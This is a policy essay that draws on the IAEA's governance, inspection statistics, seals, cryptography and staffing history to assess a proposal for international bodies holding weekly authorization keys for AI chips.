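# The IAEA's Safeguards Record as Evidence for an Agency Holding AI Chip Authorization Keys

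## The key-holding proposal and the agency taken as its model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its founding treaty, the Statute, came into force in 1957. Timor-Leste's accession in September 2026 brought the Agency to 182 member states, according to allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026). The Agency's checks on nuclear material are called safeguards. Inspectors count and measure the material, and the Agency reports what they find.

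AI chip authorization keys have so far only been proposed. The most capable AI systems run on very large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. Under some proposals, those chips would stop working unless outside bodies regularly authorized them to continue. The authorization would be a digital signature, a short string of data that only the owner of a secret key can produce and that any chip can check against a matching public key. A key holder is a body that keeps such a key and decides each period whether to sign. By withholding its signature, it could impose a soft pause, a temporary worldwide cut in available AI computing power.

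No international body holds AI chip authorization keys, so the closest available evidence is the record of institutions with related jobs. The IAEA has spent almost seventy years inspecting nuclear technology, which governments both value and fear, sometimes in countries that did not want inspectors there. Its findings were central to the crises over Iraq and then Iran. How much anyone can infer from this record about holding keys depends on how similar the two jobs are.

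### Buterin's weekly signatures

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, proposed weekly signatures for AI hardware. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) uses that abbreviation for his general outlook, "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means building technology quickly but favouring the kinds that help people defend themselves and that spread power around. Critics from the AI safety community had told him that this was fine if the world had half a century. But if human-level AI was three years away and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) another three, they said, somebody would also have to slow the dangerous work through regulation that powerful people would dislike. Buterin found this the most compelling objection to his earlier essay and asked himself which regulation he would support if the timeline were that short.

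His first answer is liability. Anyone who uses, deploys or develops an AI system that causes legally actionable damage could have to pay for it. In a variant he thinks is under-explored, the owners of equipment hijacked by an AI could also have to pay. He likes liability because it does not depend on guesses about the technology. By contrast, SB-1047, a California bill, tied its duties to models that cost over $100 million to train, a threshold that looked fragile to him once DeepSeek had trained a leading model for $6 million. But lawsuits do not reach militaries, which he thinks are the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster.

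The hardware scheme is Buterin's second option, which he would support if he became convinced that the world needs something more "muscular" than liability rules. The goal would be the ability to cut worldwide computing power by roughly 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical period. He thinks the extra time would be valuable because a year of "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

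Each piece of industrial-scale AI hardware would contain a trusted chip, a component built to resist tampering. To keep running, the hardware would need a valid signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military affiliation. If any signature were missing, it would stop. The signatures would not be specific to any machine, so nobody could authorize one device without authorizing all the others, whether in a company's data centre or a military one. Buterin suggests that the chips could optionally also require a zero-knowledge proof (a proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else) that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party can rewrite. A key holder could then not give a signature privately to a favoured user, because any signature that worked would be public and anyone could copy it.

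This all-or-nothing property is the scheme's main political advantage. A law that orders a shutdown can acquire exemptions, and Buterin expects the first to go to the military. Export controls, the usual way of regulating AI chips, rest on trusting one's own side and no other, and he would rather limit everyone equally. He aims at 90 to 99 percent rather than everything because he deliberately leaves out consumer devices, and he expects the nuisance of fetching a signature every week to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to laptops. Random inspections could verify that the hardware complies, so the scheme needs inspectors as well as signers, and the IAEA's experience is directly relevant to the inspections.

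He acknowledges that both liability and the pause button "have holes in them". He says a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today, so the pause could only be a stopgap while people build stronger defences.

Buterin says little about the signers and names no bodies to fill the role. He describes the occasion for a pause only as warning signs that near-superintelligent AI is starting to do things that risk catastrophic damage, and he doesn't say who would judge the signs or on what evidence. He returned to the subject in December 2025, when he answered Senator Bernie Sanders' call for a moratorium on data centres by recommending a pause button of the same 90 to 99 percent (Stocktwits, *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call*, 2025). By November 2026 he had moved some way towards Sanders' position. *Crypto Bubble Check* (Frances, 2026) quotes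 him as finding a slowdown in the growth of computing power "quite net good".

A suggestion from July 2026 matters more for a key holder. According to *הקריאה למאסק וצוקרברג*, a report by the Israeli news outlet Srugim, Buterin proposed "triggers", conditions fixed in advance that could set off a temporary halt. His examples were a global pandemic, a sharp rise in unemployment through automation, and signs that people were losing control of the technology. With triggers, the key holder's weekly decision would be a check against a list instead of an open judgement. That would work tolerably for unemployment, which statisticians already measure. It would work less well for loss of control, the trigger closest to the danger the hardware scheme is meant to address.

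Other designs do not need weekly signers. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of perhaps ten years in which factories would stop making chips able to train new frontier models and would instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are of little practical use for training. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* the philosopher Wesley Holliday, one of the researchers, explains that makers could also set these chips to run only approved models, and someone would then have to approve the models. Even so, most of that pause depends on what factories produce, whereas the character of the institutions matters so much to Buterin's design because it depends on what three of them do every week, indefinitely.

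### The IAEA: organs, treaty and reporting path

Buterin does not mention the IAEA, but he cites nuclear non-proliferation as a case where holding a technology back has worked so far, and adds that such strategies cannot work forever. The IAEA was founded for a somewhat different purpose. Under Article II of its Statute, its first task is to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. Its second is to ensure, "so far as it is able", that the help it gives does not further any military purpose. The Agency therefore promotes and polices the same technology, and its verification work began with checks on its own assistance.

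Every member state has one vote in the General Conference, which meets once a year, approves the budget and elects most of the Board of Governors. The Board has 35 members and makes the main decisions on safeguards. The Conference elects 22 of them for two-year terms, with a quota for each region, and the outgoing Board designates the rest for one year, choosing the states most advanced in nuclear technology. About half of the elected seats change hands every autumn. In September 2025, eleven states joined, including Lithuania, Niger and Saudi Arabia (IAEA, 2025). States care a good deal about these seats, and *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces seven decades of negotiations over the Board's composition. Negotiations over the board of an agency that could stop the world's AI hardware would probably be no easier.

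The Secretariat is the Agency's permanent international staff, including its inspectors. The Board appoints its head, the Director General, for four years with the approval of the General Conference. The Argentine diplomat Rafael Grossi held the post in November 2026 while running for Secretary-General of the United Nations, as La Nación's *Polémica en plena carrera por la ONU* (2026) reported. Under Article VII, the Director General and staff may not seek or receive instructions from anyone outside the Agency, and member states promise not to try to influence them. The same article places the Director General under the authority and control of the Board. The staff must therefore be independent of any individual government while answering to the Board's 35 member governments as a group.

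Most safeguards work today is done under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in 1970, after the Statute. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China). Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA verify that promise through a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in the country. The IAEA could take on this role because Article III of the Statute already allowed it to apply safeguards to any bilateral or multilateral arrangement at the parties' request.

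What happens when inspectors find a breach is laid down in Article XII of the IAEA's Statute:

1. The inspectors report the non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report on to the Board.
2. The Board decides whether non-compliance has occurred. If it finds that it has, it calls on the state to put matters right at once.
3. The Board reports the non-compliance to all member states, to the UN General Assembly and to the UN Security Council, the fifteen-member organ that can order sanctions or authorize force, and in which each of the five permanent members has a veto.
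4. If the state does not correct the breach within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment. On the Board's recommendation the General Conference may also suspend a persistent violator's rights of membership.

The measures in the last step are the only sanctions the Agency can impose itself. Their wording is dated and refers to a "recipient" state, one that has received nuclear help from the Agency or through it. Cutting off assistance is the closest the Agency comes to withholding a signature, but it affects only what others have supplied. A government that enriches its own uranium in machines it built itself has little to lose and little to return. Heavier sanctions are up to the Security Council, which may or may not act.

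### Reporting and signing

The IAEA and a key holder differ in what happens when they fail to act. If the IAEA's Board cannot agree on what to make of troubling evidence from its inspectors, the state's enrichment plant keeps running until the state or the Security Council decides otherwise, or another country bombs it. If a key holder's governing board cannot agree on troubling evidence about an AI system, the signature does not go out by the end of the week, and industrial AI hardware stops in every country at once, along with any hospitals, banks and ministries running on it.

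The same institutional habits would therefore have different effects in the two jobs. An international secretariat tends to want more evidence before it commits itself, and a board of governments tends to wait for wide agreement. At the IAEA both habits favour the state under suspicion, but in a key holder that must decide afresh each week they would favour a stop. A reader who correctly concludes from the IAEA's record that such bodies are slow and cautious still has to work out which outcome that slowness would favour in a key holder.

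The two acts also differ in whom they affect. A finding of non-compliance applies to one state, which may have friends on the Board, whereas a withheld signature stops everyone, including the governments on the key holder's own board. Buterin wants this because it removes the temptation to spare allies. But a key holder with good evidence against a single laboratory cannot stop that laboratory alone, and whenever it hesitates over signing, it will know that nearly everyone it would stop is innocent.

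### Two ways to be wrong

A key holder can fail in two ways. In a wrongful stop, it withholds a signature or cannot give one, even though no danger justifies a pause. The cause might be a political quarrel, an unpaid electricity bill, a cyberattack or a lost key. In a wrongful continuation, it keeps signing even though a pause is needed.

Some arithmetic shows how differently the two errors behave under Buterin's rule that all three bodies must sign. The probabilities here are purely illustrative, since nobody has measured any. Let *p* be the chance that a given body fails to sign in a given week when it ought to, and assume that failures are independent across bodies and across weeks. Three bodies signing for 52 weeks makes 156 occasions on which something can go wrong, and the hardware runs without interruption only if nothing does. The chance of at least one wrongful stop within a year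 is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^156.

If *p* is 0.1 percent, each body misses about one week in nineteen years, and the yearly risk is about 14 percent. If *p* is 1 percent, each body misses a week about every two years, and the risk is about 79 percent. To hold the yearly risk to 1 percent, each body could miss only one week in roughly three hundred years, a period more than four times as long as the IAEA has existed. The formula counts every lapse, even one repaired within an hour, so a grace period built into the chips would lower these figures.

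Let *q* be the probability that a given body signs in a week when it should refuse. The machines wrongly keep running only if all three bodies make this mistake, which has probability *q*³ if their errors are independent. In that case, even if each body does no better than a coin toss (*q* = 50 percent), the probability that all three wrongly sign is only 12.5 percent.

The assumption that the three bodies err independently is probably false. The same large states would sit on all three boards, read the same intelligence and apply the same pressure, and one cyberattack or financial crisis could disable more than one signer. The table shows the opposite extreme, where the three bodies always err together, and, for comparison, a rule that requires only two of the three signatures.

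| Rule | Wrongful stop within a year, *p* = 0.1% | Wrongful stop within a year, *p* = 1% | Wrongful continuation in a given week, *q* = 20% | Wrongful continuation in a given week, *q* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three must sign, errors independent | 14% | 79% | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| All three must sign, bodies always err together | 5% | 41% | 20% | 50% |
| Two of three suffice, errors independent | 0.02% | 1.5% | 10.4% | 50% |

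When the bodies err together, wrongful stops become rarer because three failures in the same week cause only one stop, but wrongful continuation becomes much more likely because the second and third signers no longer add any protection. Requiring only two signatures would nearly eliminate accidental stops but give up much of the ability to force a stop. Buterin's three-out-of-three rule strongly favors stopping. Any one body can start a pause, and all three must agree to end it, so a body could prolong a stop for its own reasons for as long as it could withstand the complaints.

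Errors also persist. A board that persuaded itself to sign last week despite the evidence has a reason to sign again this week, because refusing would mean admitting that it should have refused before. A pause of one to two years, by contrast, requires at least one body to refuse every week for 52 to 104 weeks while governments and companies bear the losses.

Buterin argues that until a critical moment arrives, having the ability to pause would do developers little harm. That holds only if *p* is tiny. The easiest way to make it tiny is to have staff or software sign routinely every week unless the governing board steps in. The machines then keep running if the board does nothing, and *q* rises because a pause requires a group of governments to agree and act against their own routine. The IAEA's Board is in the same position whenever its inspectors report a problem.

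## How inspectors measure and monitor, and how skilled the staff are

The Board of Governors can act only on what inspectors report, so its decisions depend on reliable measurements. Most inspection work resembles a financial audit. A state declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors check the declaration against the material. The method is largely statistical, so an outsider can calculate how much material, in kilograms, inspectors will detect or miss.

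### Declarations, stocktaking and sampling

Checks on a plant begin when the state sends the design details to the IAEA. Inspectors visit to confirm that the building matches them, and the Agency uses the layout to choose where to measure and put cameras. The plant's operator divides it into material balance areas, zones in which it can measure everything that enters and leaves, and keeps a ledger for each one. The state reports changes in these ledgers to the IAEA.

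About once a year the operator takes a physical inventory, a complete count of the material on hand, and inspectors arrive during the count or soon after. At most reactors this is straightforward because the fuel comes in numbered assemblies. If the ledger lists 157, the inspectors should find 157. Plants that handle uranium or plutonium as gas, liquid or powder have no pieces to count, so the operator has to rely on scales, volume measurements and chemical analysis, and the measured stock never quite matches the ledger.

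The Agency measures nuclear material in significant quantities. Its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) defines one significant quantity as roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of the fissile isotope uranium-235 in high enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium below that level. The figures allow for material lost in making a bomb. Around 2020 the world's safeguarded material came to more than 200,000 significant quantities, far too much to measure piece by piece.

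Inspectors therefore test a random sample, and they calculate its size from a formula:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here *N* is the number of containers, *β* is the chance the Agency will accept of missing a theft, and *D* is the number of containers a thief would have to empty to obtain the amount in question. If a store holds 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, a thief who wants 8 kg must empty four. To have a 95 percent chance of testing at least one of those four, inspectors must test 106 cans. For a 50 percent chance, they must test 32.

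A cleverer thief would take 1 kg from each of eight cans. Inspectors would then need only 63 tests for a 95 percent chance of finding a short can, but they would need an instrument that can tell a half-full can from a full one. If the thief removed 40 g from every can in the store, every can tested would be short, but only very precise measurement could reveal it. Inspectors therefore combine many quick checks, such as counting items and holding a radiation detector against them, with laboratory chemical analysis of a few samples.

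The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into finished bomb components in seven to ten days. Starting from pure plutonium compounds such as the oxide would take one to three weeks, from spent reactor fuel one to three months, and from low enriched uranium three to twelve months. The Agency's traditional timeliness goals, which are based on these estimates, are to detect the sudden loss of a significant quantity within one month for separated plutonium and high enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel, and a year for low enriched uranium. Under the one-month goal, a state that seized plutonium oxide the day after an inspection could finish the metal parts before the inspectors returned.

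### What a yearly balance can detect

The central calculation in nuclear accounting is the material balance. Over the period between two inventories,

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, adds 8,000 kg, ships out 7,900 kg and finds 540 kg in its closing inventory. According to its records it should have 600 kg, so 60 kg is unaccounted for, enough for seven bombs. Someone may have stolen it, but it is just as possible that plutonium has stuck to the inside of pipes and tanks, or that an instrument at the entrance reads slightly high. A discrepancy of exactly zero would be surprising at a plant of this kind.

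Whether a missing 60 kg is alarming depends on how accurate the measurements are. The IAEA publishes the uncertainty it expects at each type of plant, based on operating experience from the 1970s. The standard deviation (the typical size of a random error) is 0.2 percent at an enrichment plant, 0.5 percent at a plant making plutonium fuel and 1 percent at a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel. For a reprocessing plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, close to the design capacity of Japan's plant at Rokkasho, 1 percent is 80 kg, so the missing 60 kg would be well within the ordinary error.

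If measurement errors follow a normal distribution and the Agency accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm each year, it must set the alarm at a measured loss of 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. If the plant has lost exactly 132 kg, the chance of an alarm is only 50 percent, because measurement error is as likely to push the result below the threshold as above it. For a 95 percent chance, the true loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations above the threshold, which brings the total to about 3.3 standard deviations, or some 260 kg.

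| Plutonium actually missing over the year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16 | 50% |
| 263 kg | 33 | 95% |

The annual balance is therefore nearly useless for detecting the theft of one bomb's worth of plutonium from a large reprocessing plant, because the chance of an alarm is barely higher than if nothing were missing. This is due more to the size of the plant than to the inspectors. At a small laboratory with 10 kg of plutonium, the same 1 percent measurement error would be only 100 g.

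The IAEA describes the usual false-alarm rate as very small and gives 1 percent as an example. Lowering the rate from 5 percent to 1 percent raises the loss that inspectors would detect with 95 percent probability to about 320 kg. For a key holder, a false alarm corresponds to wrongly stopping the chips, and a missed theft to wrongly letting them run. Changing the threshold cannot reduce both errors; only better measurement can. The IAEA can tolerate an occasional false alarm because it leads to more measurements and questions to the operator while the plant keeps running. If a key holder tied its signature automatically to a reading, the same alarm would stop the chips.

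In what the Agency calls diversion into MUF (material unaccounted for), a diverter removes plutonium and records the true, lower stock, hoping the gap will pass for measurement error. Overstating how much plutonium left as waste makes the gap smaller. The diverter can instead leave the books unchanged, so that they balance but list material that isn't there. Only the inspectors' own measurements can expose this, so the Agency compares the operator's figures with its own and computes a second balance from them.

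### More frequent balances, and what cameras add

One remedy is to balance the material accounts more often. In near-real-time accountancy, the operator continually updates detailed stock records and makes them available to the Agency without waiting for the annual count. The same plant processes about 670 kg a month, and a 1 percent measurement error on that is 6.7 kg. By rough calculation, the smallest loss that inspectors would detect with 95 percent probability falls from about 260 kg to about 22 kg, and they would know within weeks. This estimate is optimistic because the pipes and tanks always contain plutonium, and the operator can often only estimate how much.

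If each of the twelve yearly tests has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, a plant with no missing material would also have a 46 percent chance of at least one alarm within the year. If the Agency raised the monthly threshold to bring the yearly risk back to 5 percent, the detectable loss would rise to about 29 kg, still more than three significant quantities.

Slow theft is harder to detect. Someone who took 5 kg a month would have 60 kg after a year without ever causing a large monthly discrepancy. Inspectors can add the monthly results together. If the errors are random, they partly cancel out, leaving an uncertainty for the year of about 23 kg and a detectable loss of about 76 kg. But if the error comes from an instrument that always reads 1 percent too high, the monthly errors add up, so the yearly uncertainty is 80 kg again and the detectable loss goes back to 260 kg.

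The Agency therefore backs the accounts with surveillance. Anyone removing 260 kg of plutonium from a plant would have to use a door, a hatch or a pipe, so inspectors put cameras and radiation detectors along those routes. They also install unattended instruments that measure material around the clock as it moves. The combination is much stronger than the balance alone, but it no longer gives a single figure for the chance of detection, because a reviewer has to judge whether something on the film has an innocent explanation.

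The error rates of AI compute monitoring are less well understood than those of nuclear accounting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) reviewed twenty mechanisms for governing AI through its hardware and found no published false-positive rate for detecting AI training from a data centre's power consumption. Classifiers have identified training workloads with 95 percent accuracy when operators cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise the work. The IAEA knows that its material balance may miss 33 bombs' worth of plutonium, whereas a key holder relying on power readings would not yet know how often they were wrong.

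### Seals, cameras and the Agency's own cryptography

Once inspectors have verified a drum of plutonium, they try to preserve continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that nobody has moved or opened the drum. Measuring it again every month would be slow and expensive. Around 2020 the Agency had nearly 25,000 seals in place and more than 1,500 cameras at nuclear facilities.

An IAEA seal reveals tampering but does not prevent access. Passive seals have no electronics, and inspectors recognise each one by its number and individual markings. Inspectors used to send many of them to Vienna for checking, but the Agency is replacing its older type with one that they can verify on the spot. Active seals contain a battery and a circuit that monitors a loop, often a fibre-optic cable, and records every opening and closing. With either type, the inspector must also examine the container, since someone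 could cut through the back and leave the seal intact.

A broken seal alone proves little, because a worker may have knocked it off or the operator may have had to open the container in an emergency. Inspectors measure the contents again to find out whether anything is missing. Where remeasuring would be very difficult, as with spent fuel in a thick storage cask, the Agency normally uses two independent systems so that the record continues if one fails. If inspectors lose all access, the record lapses and they must rebuild it from the start. The IAEA (2026) has noted that it went nearly a year without being able to verify Iran's enriched uranium, far longer than its normal practice allows.

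Remote systems can bridge some gaps in access. During the war in Ukraine, cameras and unattended instruments maintained continuity of knowledge at plants that inspectors had difficulty reaching, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Worldwide, the Agency's digital cameras, electronic seals and measuring systems were available more than 99.9 percent of the time in the year to June 2025. The Agency calculated this figure by dividing failures by uses and subtracting the result from one.

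A failure rate of one in a thousand is excellent for a camera, but three signers with that rate would run the 14 percent yearly risk of a wrongful stop calculated earlier, so a key holder would need to be more reliable. Engineers could probably make the signing equipment reliable enough with spare units and regular maintenance, as the IAEA does with its cameras, but these measures would not help if the governing board could not agree.

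All this equipment stands in buildings that belong to the party under inspection, so the Agency must be able to tell a genuine picture from a forged one. It uses cryptographic authentication to show that data came from a particular device and that nobody has altered them. Separately, encryption lets only authorized IAEA staff read the data. The Agency or outside experts check new devices for weaknesses before they go into the field. If someone compromises a component that a device's security depends on, the IAEA treats the device's data as unusable for its conclusions, even if they look normal.

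The Agency is moving to a new electronic seal, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, which it had deployed at eight facilities in four states by mid-2025. "Asymmetric" refers to the pairing of a secret key with a public key, which authorization signatures for AI chips would also use. Such a seal uses a secret key stored inside it to sign its record of openings and closings, and an inspector checks the signature with the public key.

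The IAEA therefore has real cryptographic experience, but mostly in checking signatures that its devices produce, whereas the key holder in Buterin's scheme would produce signatures for millions of chips to check. The Agency also keeps some secrets, including the means of decrypting its data, and it registers devices, replaces keys and retires old equipment on several continents. But a thief who extracted the key from one seal could forge the history of only one container, and inspectors could respond by opening the container and measuring its contents. Someone who stole an authorization key would have one of the three signatures needed to run every industrial AI chip in the world, and nobody could undo any computing done before the theft was discovered.

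Ansari argues that AI chips should meet the IAEA's standard, which is that tampering must leave evidence, because no chip can withstand every attack by a state that has it in a laboratory. Attacks on individual chips are hard to scale, since a state would have to cut open and alter thousands of them one at a time. The standard seems right for chips if inspectors visit often enough. A pause of one or two years gives them time to find altered hardware, but not if they visit only once a year. The standard is less suitable for the authorization key, because learning of a theft after it has happened is of limited use.

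A recent system for Finland's spent fuel comes closer to a signature. Finland is preparing to seal the fuel in canisters and bury it in a deep repository, after which nobody can easily measure it again. With the European Commission, the Agency has built the first prototype of a Near Real Time System for the site. The software compares the operator's declarations with data from the Agency's instruments. If everything has arrived and matches, it can notify the operator, who may then take a step that is often irreversible, such as welding a canister shut.

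Here an industrial process waits for a go-ahead that an IAEA system gives routinely and on a schedule. The decision is far simpler than a weekly judgment on the state of AI, since the software only has to check whether two sets of records agree. A missing notification delays one canister, and the fuel can stay where it is. Even so, this system's record over the next decade will be more useful to designers of a key holder than most of the Agency's older history, because it will show how often the go-ahead fails to arrive for reasons unrelated to diversion.

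Outsiders have broken into the Agency's ordinary computers at least once. In November 2012 the IAEA confirmed that hackers had stolen information from an old server it had already taken out of service, after a group calling itself Parastoo published the contact details of experts who had worked with the Agency. The loss was embarrassing but did not involve inspection data. Still, an attacker would look for neglected equipment like this in a body that held an authorization key.

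### Swabs, laboratories and satellite images

Accounts, seals and cameras cover material a state has declared. To look for undeclared activities, inspectors take environmental samples, usually by wiping surfaces with clean cotton cloth. Handling uranium or plutonium almost always leaves particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across, which are very hard to remove completely.

The sampling procedure mostly guards against contamination. Technicians assemble the sampling kits in a clean room. At the site, two people work together and only one touches the cloth. Before they go in, they can swipe their own hands and clothes so that the laboratory can recognise particles they brought with them. The laboratory first screens each sample for radioactivity. It may then dissolve the whole cloth to find the average composition, or pick out single particles and measure the isotopes in each. Measuring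 single particles reveals more. If a plant has declared only low enriched uranium and one particle in a million is highly enriched, the average will hardly change, but the measurement of that particle will show the high enrichment. It will not show who made the material or where, and the state gets a chance to explain.

The Agency has its own laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and helps run another at Rokkasho for samples taken there. It also relies on the other members of a network of 26 qualified laboratories, which includes its own and covers thirteen countries and the European Commission. The IAEA lists the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France among the thirteen. It regularly sends the same material to several laboratories to check that their results agree. These comparisons catch poor work, and because the laboratories are in many countries, it is hard for any one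 government to slant a result without another laboratory noticing.

Analysts can now choose satellite images directly from commercial providers' online catalogues. Radar satellites can take images through cloud and at night, and other satellites pass over the same place often enough to show a building going up. Analysts also search trade data and public sources, using software that sorts the results first. Image-recognition software has begun to do some of the review of surveillance footage, which has long stretches in which nothing happens. By mid-2025 the Agency had authorized its use at seven facilities in Canada.

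All of this goes to a state evaluation group, a team of staff with different specialities that assesses one country as a whole. The group identifies every technically plausible route the country could take to a significant quantity of bomb material, estimates how long each would take, and directs more inspections at routes that are short or involve sensitive material. A route that takes two years or less counts as "near term". The group does not judge whether the government wants a bomb. By mid-2025 the Agency had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states, all of which had accepted the Additional Protocol and had a clean overall conclusion, but not yet to the more difficult countries.

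### The people who do it

Published counts of the IAEA's inspectors conflict. In The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources*, John Tilemann, a former chief of staff to two Directors General, and John Carlson, a safeguards specialist, put the number at about 800. The IAEA says its entire safeguards department, including technical and analytical support divisions, has almost 850 people from 95 countries, so the figure of 800 almost certainly includes laboratory and office staff.

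Time in the field also suggests that fewer than 800 people do the regular inspecting. Nuclear Engineering International reported that inspectors spent just over 14,000 calendar days at nuclear sites in 2023. Divided among 800 people, that would be less than 18 days each, which seems low for people whose job is to inspect. If a working inspector spends 50 days a year on site, about 280 people could cover it. The IAEA reported that inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in 2024 at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Inspectors therefore visit the average location two or three times a year, and the Agency relies on its equipment in between.

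The Statute requires the Agency above all to recruit staff of the highest efficiency, technical competence and integrity. Subject to that, the Agency must pay due regard to members' contributions and recruit as widely across the world as it can. These aims can conflict because countries with large nuclear industries have most of the experienced candidates. The Agency therefore runs traineeships for people from other countries. New inspectors also take an introductory course before they begin regular fieldwork. A state can object to a particular inspector, so even a well-trained one may be unable to work in the country where the Agency most needs him.

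Length of service is a more serious constraint. Most professional staff work on fixed-term contracts, normally for no more than about seven years, with exceptions for people who are hard to replace. This spreads posts among member states, brings in recent knowledge of industry and sends people home who understand safeguards. But a good inspector may leave just after learning to notice when an operator's answer is slightly wrong. In 2005 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned that the Agency could soon face a staffing crisis because so many experienced inspectors and managers were due to leave within five years. The Agency is still inspecting, so the warning now looks too gloomy. The concern was reasonable, though, and the Agency still loses experienced staff in the same way. If an agency held a key, departing staff would also know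 how it guards the key, so its procedures would have to remain secure even if they described them to others.

Skilled inspectors can still look in the wrong place. In *Transforming Nuclear Safeguards Culture* (2022), the IAEA scholar Trevor Findlay found that the Agency's organisational habits contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret programme before 1991, when inspectors concentrated on verifying what states had declared. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) connect the culture to the design of the safeguards system at each stage, from its early years to the present practice of assessing each state as a whole. If they are right, staff before 1991 were competently doing what the system required, and finding the Iraqi programme would have taken a different task rather than better recruits. The task now includes judgements that can't be reduced to a formula, and the Agency's specialists have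 sometimes made them well, as with Iraq's aluminium tubes in 2003.

The Agency could not do the work with its own staff alone. Under national support programmes, member states supply technical help, often free of charge. Germany's programme provided new software for a hand-held radiation detector, and other programmes contribute reference materials for laboratories. Experts from the European Commission and thirteen states, including Russia and the United States, helped the Secretariat define a model secret nuclear plant, which evaluators use to estimate how fast a country could build a real one. Governments also lend specialists, known as cost-free experts, and continue to pay their salaries. The Agency's dependence on this help is unlikely to shrink, since *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* holds the regular budget at zero nominal growth.

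It gives the Agency access to expertise that it could never afford to hire, but it also means that the states being inspected, or their rivals, help to make the inspection tools. To protect against interference, the IAEA itself tests and authorizes every instrument before use, and it requires special arrangements for equipment that it shares with a state or an operator. This appears to be enough for ordinary measurements, because another laboratory or a second visit can check the result. A seconded engineer who worked on a key holder's signing system would be harder to check, and a second visit would not show whether he had given his government a copy of the key.

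## Legal access: the Additional Protocol and the states it does not bind

Inspectors can take swab samples only in buildings they are allowed to enter. The IAEA's right of entry comes from agreements that each state signs individually, and until 1997 those agreements gave inspectors little routine access beyond the places a state had declared. Iraq was able to hide a great deal under those rules.

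### What Iraq hid before 1991

Iraq joined the non-proliferation treaty in 1969, and its comprehensive safeguards agreement came into force in 1972. Most of its declared nuclear work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre south-east of Baghdad. Inspectors came about twice a year to check the high enriched uranium fuel of its research reactors, and always found it there. In the 1980s Iraq also had thousands of people working secretly on a bomb. They enriched uranium with large electromagnets at Tarmiya, began a second, similar plant, developed centrifuges and worked on the design of the weapon. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, close to the buildings the inspectors visited.

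After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to extract bomb material from its safeguarded reactor fuel. Inspectors checked the fuel that November and found it in place. Inspections were months apart, so Iraq would have had time to start dissolving the fuel before the next one, but the war of January 1991 stopped the project.

The Security Council then ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear weapons work and let the IAEA inspect anywhere in the country. In June 1991 inspectors found Iraqi trucks carrying away parts of the electromagnets, and guards fired over the inspectors' heads. Within months the Agency had uncovered most of the programme. Leads from a defector and American intelligence helped a good deal, but the inspectors could follow them up only because they now had the right to visit any site.

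The earlier rules came from the 1971 model text for comprehensive safeguards agreements (INFCIRC/153). A declaration under such an agreement should be both correct and complete, a standard that the IAEA's General Conference repeated in 2024. Inspectors can test whether a declaration is correct by comparing it with the material. To test whether it is complete, they have to look for anything it leaves out, and the 1971 text gave them few ways to do that.

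On routine inspections, Agency inspectors could visit only agreed "strategic points" inside declared facilities. Under the usual arrangements, a state didn't have to tell the Agency about a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so Iraq broke no rule merely by building its second enrichment plant. A workshop that made centrifuge parts but held no uranium was outside the system.

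These limits were deliberate. West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries helped negotiate the text, and they did not want inspectors to learn their companies' secrets or burden their nuclear industries while the five nuclear-weapon states escaped inspection. They accepted the treaty on condition that the checks would be light. The habit of concentrating on declared material developed under these rules, and Findlay partly blames it for the failure in Iraq.

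### From Programme 93+2 to the model text

In February 1992 the Board called on states to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it, and it reaffirmed that the Agency could ask to inspect undeclared places in special cases. A larger reform, Programme 93+2, began in 1993. It was named for the two years the Secretariat had to produce proposals, in time for the 1995 conference on whether to extend the non-proliferation treaty.

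The staff divided their proposals by legal authority. Existing agreements already allowed some measures, such as taking swabs in places inspectors were visiting anyway, so the Agency could introduce these at once. Others required new rights, which only states could grant, and a committee open to all member states negotiated these in 1996 and 1997. The subject was contentious enough that *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), an American laboratory history, devotes the first of its three volumes to "setting the stage" from 1991 to 1996.

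The Board approved the result, the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), in May 1997. Australia signed the first protocol based on it on 23 September 1997, according to a note published with an introduction by Rames, then of the IAEA's legal division.

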